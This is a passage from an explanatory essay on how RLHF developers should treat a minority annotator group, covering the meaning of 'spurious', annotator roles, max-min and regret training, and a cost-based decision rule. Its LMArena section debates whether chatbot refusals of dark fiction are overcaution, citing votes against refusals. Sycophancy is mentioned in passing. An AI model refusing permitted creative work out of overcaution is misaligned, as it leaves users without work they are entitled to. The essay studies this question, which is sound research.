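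Source models and randomly assigned batches are better candidates. If B's members really care about caution, they should prefer cautious answers whichever chatbot wrote them. If they favor lists as a sign of quality, that preference should weaken for a chatbot whose lists are poor.

### What "spurious" means

Suppose the developer does learn the causes and finds a group whose members reliably choose shorter answers on every topic, even when the answers have been edited to differ only in length. Should a reward model learn this preference?

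Researchers have treated length preferences in opposite ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* treats a reward model's preference for length as a bias to remove. But in an early experiment with movie reviews, Chakraborty and colleagues used a preference for concise text to define the minority whose views they wanted to protect. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates three groups of 20 raters. One group prefers answers of 20–35 words, another prefers detailed answers of 60–90 words, and the third prefers technical answers of 40–60 words. The paper treats averaging these preferences as a fairness failure.

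Part of the disagreement is about the word "spurious". In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used this definition. The others mostly relied on four looser meanings, and some papers used more than one. Applied to the taste for short answers, they give different verdicts:

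| Meaning of "spurious" | Share of papers | Is the taste for short answers spurious? |
|---|---|---|
| not causal | 4% | no, since shortening an answer changes the choice |
| irrelevant to the task | 36% | yes if the reward model should judge accuracy, no if it should predict what users like |
| fails on new data | 44% | no, since it holds on new topics |
| not what a human would use | 18% | no, since humans used it |
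| harmful | 28% | only where brevity cuts something the reader needs |

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a feature is spurious usually depends on what the developer intends, not on the data. One of their examples is a photograph of an angler holding a tench, a kind of fish. In a well-known image dataset, the correct label is "tench", and everything else in the picture counts as irrelevant only because the dataset has no label for anglers.

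Once a developer has stated what the reward model is for, evidence can show whether a preference serves that purpose, so the question isn't arbitrary. The developer should state the purpose before looking at the groups, because otherwise it will be easy to call any inconvenient preference spurious.

### Three roles for annotators

The purpose depends partly on why the developer asked annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. In the extension role, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to examine. In the evidence role, they provide information about facts or about what a community prefers. In the authority role, they have a right to help decide how the chatbot behaves because they represent the public.

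The same group looks quite different in each role:

| Role | B's taste for lists | B's wish for more caution |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | an error if the developer prefers prose | an error if the developer's policy is to answer directly |
| Evidence about facts | irrelevant, unless lists make errors easier to spot | useful to the extent that members understand the risks |
| Evidence about preferences | an estimate of how many people like lists | an estimate of how many people want caution |
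| Authority | a legitimate wish, though little depends on it | a claim that the developer should normally respect |

The role also determines how to recruit and check annotators. OpenAI said it was aligning InstructGPT to its own researchers' preferences, and it tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. This makes sense for extension, but not for a developer who wants to find minority views, because it removes many of the people who hold them before any algorithm is run. Coyne calls this kind of conflict "self-defeat". Low agreement between annotators is a warning sign in the extension role, but we would expect it if they are representing a divided public.

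Some roles can be combined. Juries, for instance, have authority partly because they are drawn at random and partly because they tend to get the facts right. But extension and authority can't be combined, since a developer can't both defer to annotators and overrule them whenever they disagree.

Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of question. Tone and style mostly fall under extension, partly because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy falls under authority. Deciding what counts as offensive requires evidence about preferences, and deciding the right dose of a medicine requires evidence about facts.

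Under this scheme, the developer can overrule B's taste for lists. B's wish for caution raises two questions. The first, whether running on a sore knee causes damage, is factual, and a few doctors can answer it better than 140 laypeople. The second is how much risk a chatbot should let an informed adult take. Reasonable people disagree about that, so B's views have more weight there.

One difficulty with this is that format isn't always a matter of style. Someone who uses a screen reader or has trouble with dense text may need a particular layout, and the company's interest in its own voice seems a poor reason to refuse it.

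Second, authority gives B less protection than it may seem to. In Coyne's account, annotators' authority comes from being a random or representative sample of the public, together with the developer's consent. An ordinary pool of paid annotators is neither random nor representative. Even in a proper sample, the authority belongs to all 400 people, and majority rule is the usual starting point. A duty on the developer to give B special weight would require a further argument about fairness to minorities. Coyne allows for such weighting but doesn't work out when it's justified, or how to balance the separate kinds of question.

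### The case of refusals on LMArena

These choices matter a great deal for LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points after controlling for length, the largest effect of any feature in the data. When they read the pairs with the strongest values of this feature, they found that voters nearly always chose an unsafe answer over a refusal.

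They treated these votes as mistakes, reversed up to 1,000 of them, and trained a small reward model on the modified data. The model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test in which guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics, didn't change by more than the margin of error.

There is a good case for calling the original votes errors. The reward model's score of 8.9% means that it had learned to prefer unsafe answers fairly systematically. In one published example, the losing response declined to write a scene that dwelled on a child character's body. Third parties whom an answer could hurt had no vote. The voters are also an unusual sample, because LMArena's users write their own prompts, so the people judging a refusal are mostly those whose request the chatbot just refused. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along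 with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points.

The voters could also be expressing a value. Many people believe that adults should be free to read and write unpleasant fiction without a chatbot lecturing them about it. Another refused request was for a comic interview with a plane crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers, and plenty of published fiction is darker than that. The voters also disliked responses that avoided sexual content, by 14 points, and this remained true after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so they weren't only annoyed at refusals.

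The improvement on the safety test doesn't show which of these views is right. The test already contains a judgment about which requests a chatbot should refuse, so training on votes changed to match that judgment should raise the score whether or not the voters were wrong. The experiment does show that a developer can override the voters without making the reward model worse at other things.

Whether the developer should correct the votes depends on which of Coyne's roles they play. In the extension role, the developer can correct them. If they are evidence about what LMArena's users want, reversing them falsifies the evidence. They carry little authority because the voters were self-selected. In Bell and Wang's terms, the preference against refusals is causal, as far as anyone can tell, and clearly human, so the best argument against it is that it does harm.

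That argument is convincing for requests that endanger others but much less so for tasteless stories. The feature covers both, so a developer should separate them before reversing any votes. The developer should also record the change as a policy decision and keep the original votes, because other people use the same data for other purposes. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

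### The cost of each mistake

A developer who is unsure about B can mistakenly erase a real minority, or protect a group that doesn't exist or whose members share only a preference for lists.

Chakraborty and colleagues derived a minimum for the first cost. If a single reward model serves everyone, the distance between its parameters and the ones that would suit a particular group is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

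Here η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how far its choices differ from other people's, and D limits the size of the numbers that describe a response. Smaller and more distinctive groups therefore lose more. In the movie review experiment, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness.

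The bound is the same whether a group differs over brevity or over medical risk, so a developer can't use it to judge how much the loss matters. Missing a warning about a drug may harm a user much more than getting a longer movie review than they wanted.

Protecting a small group doesn't always work, even when the group is real. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the movie review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Max-min training brought the minority close to parity only when it made up at least about 20% of the population. Below that, there was too little data to learn what its members wanted. B is above that threshold at 35%, but a group of 40 people out of 400 (10%) would probably get the drawbacks of max-min training without much of the benefit.

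The second mistake can be worse than it sounds, because methods that focus on the worst-off group tend to pick out noisy groups. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their model, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal chatbot would spread its answers most widely, because many answers are about equally good for that group. Careless annotators also produce a reward model that rates many answers about equally.

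*Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) shows the effect in ordinary classifiers trained with Group-DRO, a method that always trains on the group with the highest loss. In one test, two groups had 450 examples each, a third had 100, and one of the large groups had 20% of its labels flipped. Group-DRO trained only on the group with flipped labels. Its loss on the worst group in clean test data was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the paper's alternative, which trains on whichever group's update most reduces the average loss across all groups. In another test, with groups of 499, 499 and 2 examples, Group-DRO gave the group of two as much weight as one of the large groups.

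Real data have the same problem. *DORO* (2021) reports that on a dataset about criminal reoffending, worst-case methods became stable only after the researchers removed outliers. Flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data made those methods much worse but barely affected ordinary training. Searching for groups among badly predicted examples doesn't help either. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added label errors to image datasets and found that one such method mostly gave extra weight to the mislabeled images, and its model memorized them. None of these experiments involved training a chatbot, but max-min training selects which group to follow in much the same way.

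Suppose one reward model has to serve a consistent group, whose members pick their preferred answer 80% of the time, and a group that clicks at random. The best possible log loss is 0.500 for the consistent group and 0.693 for the random one. The model can keep the random group's loss down to 0.693 only by giving every answer a 50% chance. Minimizing the worst group's loss therefore produces a reward model that has learned nothing about the consistent group's preferences.

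A partial remedy is to minimize the worst group's *regret*, the gap between its loss and the lowest loss it could have had. This objective excludes the loss that random clicking makes unavoidable. In this example, the best compromise gives the consistent group's preferred answer a 66% chance instead of 50%, which is enough to rank the answers correctly. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) develops guarantees for objectives of this kind. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) studies how to compress data from several sources. In one of its simulations, noise that varied between sources made the usual worst-case method perform worse, while the regret version found nearly the same solution as it did without noise.

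Regret would suit max-min training particularly well. The developer would compare each group's average score for the shared chatbot with its score for a chatbot trained for that group alone. Both scores come from the same reward model, so it doesn't matter that the groups' scores lack a common zero. A group that clicks at random would have almost no regret, provided its reward model hadn't overfitted to the random clicks. But people who consistently like lists would have real regret, so the developer can't tell from regret whether lists deserve protection.

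The two costs can be combined into a rule. If E is the cost of erasing a real value group and F is the cost of protecting a false one, protecting B is the better choice when

probability that B is a value group > F / (F + E)

Suppose erasing B's wish for caution would harm each of its 140 members by one unit, and giving everyone unnecessary lists would harm each of A's 260 members by 0.2 units. Then E is 140, F is 52, and the threshold is 27%. The numbers are invented, and the rule leaves out what A's members give up when B is real. But the example shows that a developer needn't be sure about B to protect it, and that F depends heavily on how the developer uses the group. With separate chatbots, a mistake would mostly give lists to people who like them, so the threshold would be close to zero.

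### Choosing what to do

**Keeping the group** makes sense if B's preference for caution persists in the crossed design and its members' views should count on the question. When the evidence is weaker, the shared method in *SharedRep-RLHF* is a reasonable compromise. It learns one set of underlying traits from everyone's choices, and only the weights on those traits differ by group. If A and B are alike, their weights should be similar and little is lost. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, the method beat max-min training by up to 20% in win rate. But their analysis assumes the groups are known, so it offers no protection against spurious groups produced by the algorithm.

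The developer should **merge the groups** if B doesn't reappear on new prompts, or if its members contradict themselves about as often as people who guess. The developer should still keep the annotators' individual records, since B may have failed these tests only because too few pairs differed in caution.

**Adjusting for the feature** is appropriate if the group's preference for lists comes from something other than a wish for caution, or if lists are a proxy for quality. It is the wrong choice for refusals and warnings when members express their preference for caution by choosing them.

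Personalizing only style makes sense if people differ over format and their other differences are uncertain. Movva and colleagues tried this on the Community Alignment dataset. They first fitted a general model to annotators with few judgments. Then, for each more active annotator, they used between one and 16 conversations to adjust only the slope for prose versus lists, leaving every other preference at the general value.

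This improved predictions by up to 1.1% in AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. The gain was largest with 16 conversations. With fewer, picking conversations whose responses differed strongly in format helped.

The improvement is small, and methods that adjust everything at once may well predict better, but with this approach nobody has to decide whether B exists. Someone who likes prose gets prose, and the chatbot doesn't start telling people what they want to hear about politics or religion. However, the approach does nothing for people who want more caution, and the developer should check that removing lists doesn't also remove warnings.

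**Collecting more data** is worthwhile if a plausible result would change the decision. If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that B is a value group and the threshold is 27%, a crossed experiment that could bring the estimate down to 10% is worth running. If B would get its own chatbot whatever the result, the experiment can wait. Until the results arrive, the developer can personalize format, which is easy to reverse, and leave B's reward model out of max-min training, where a mistake would affect everyone.
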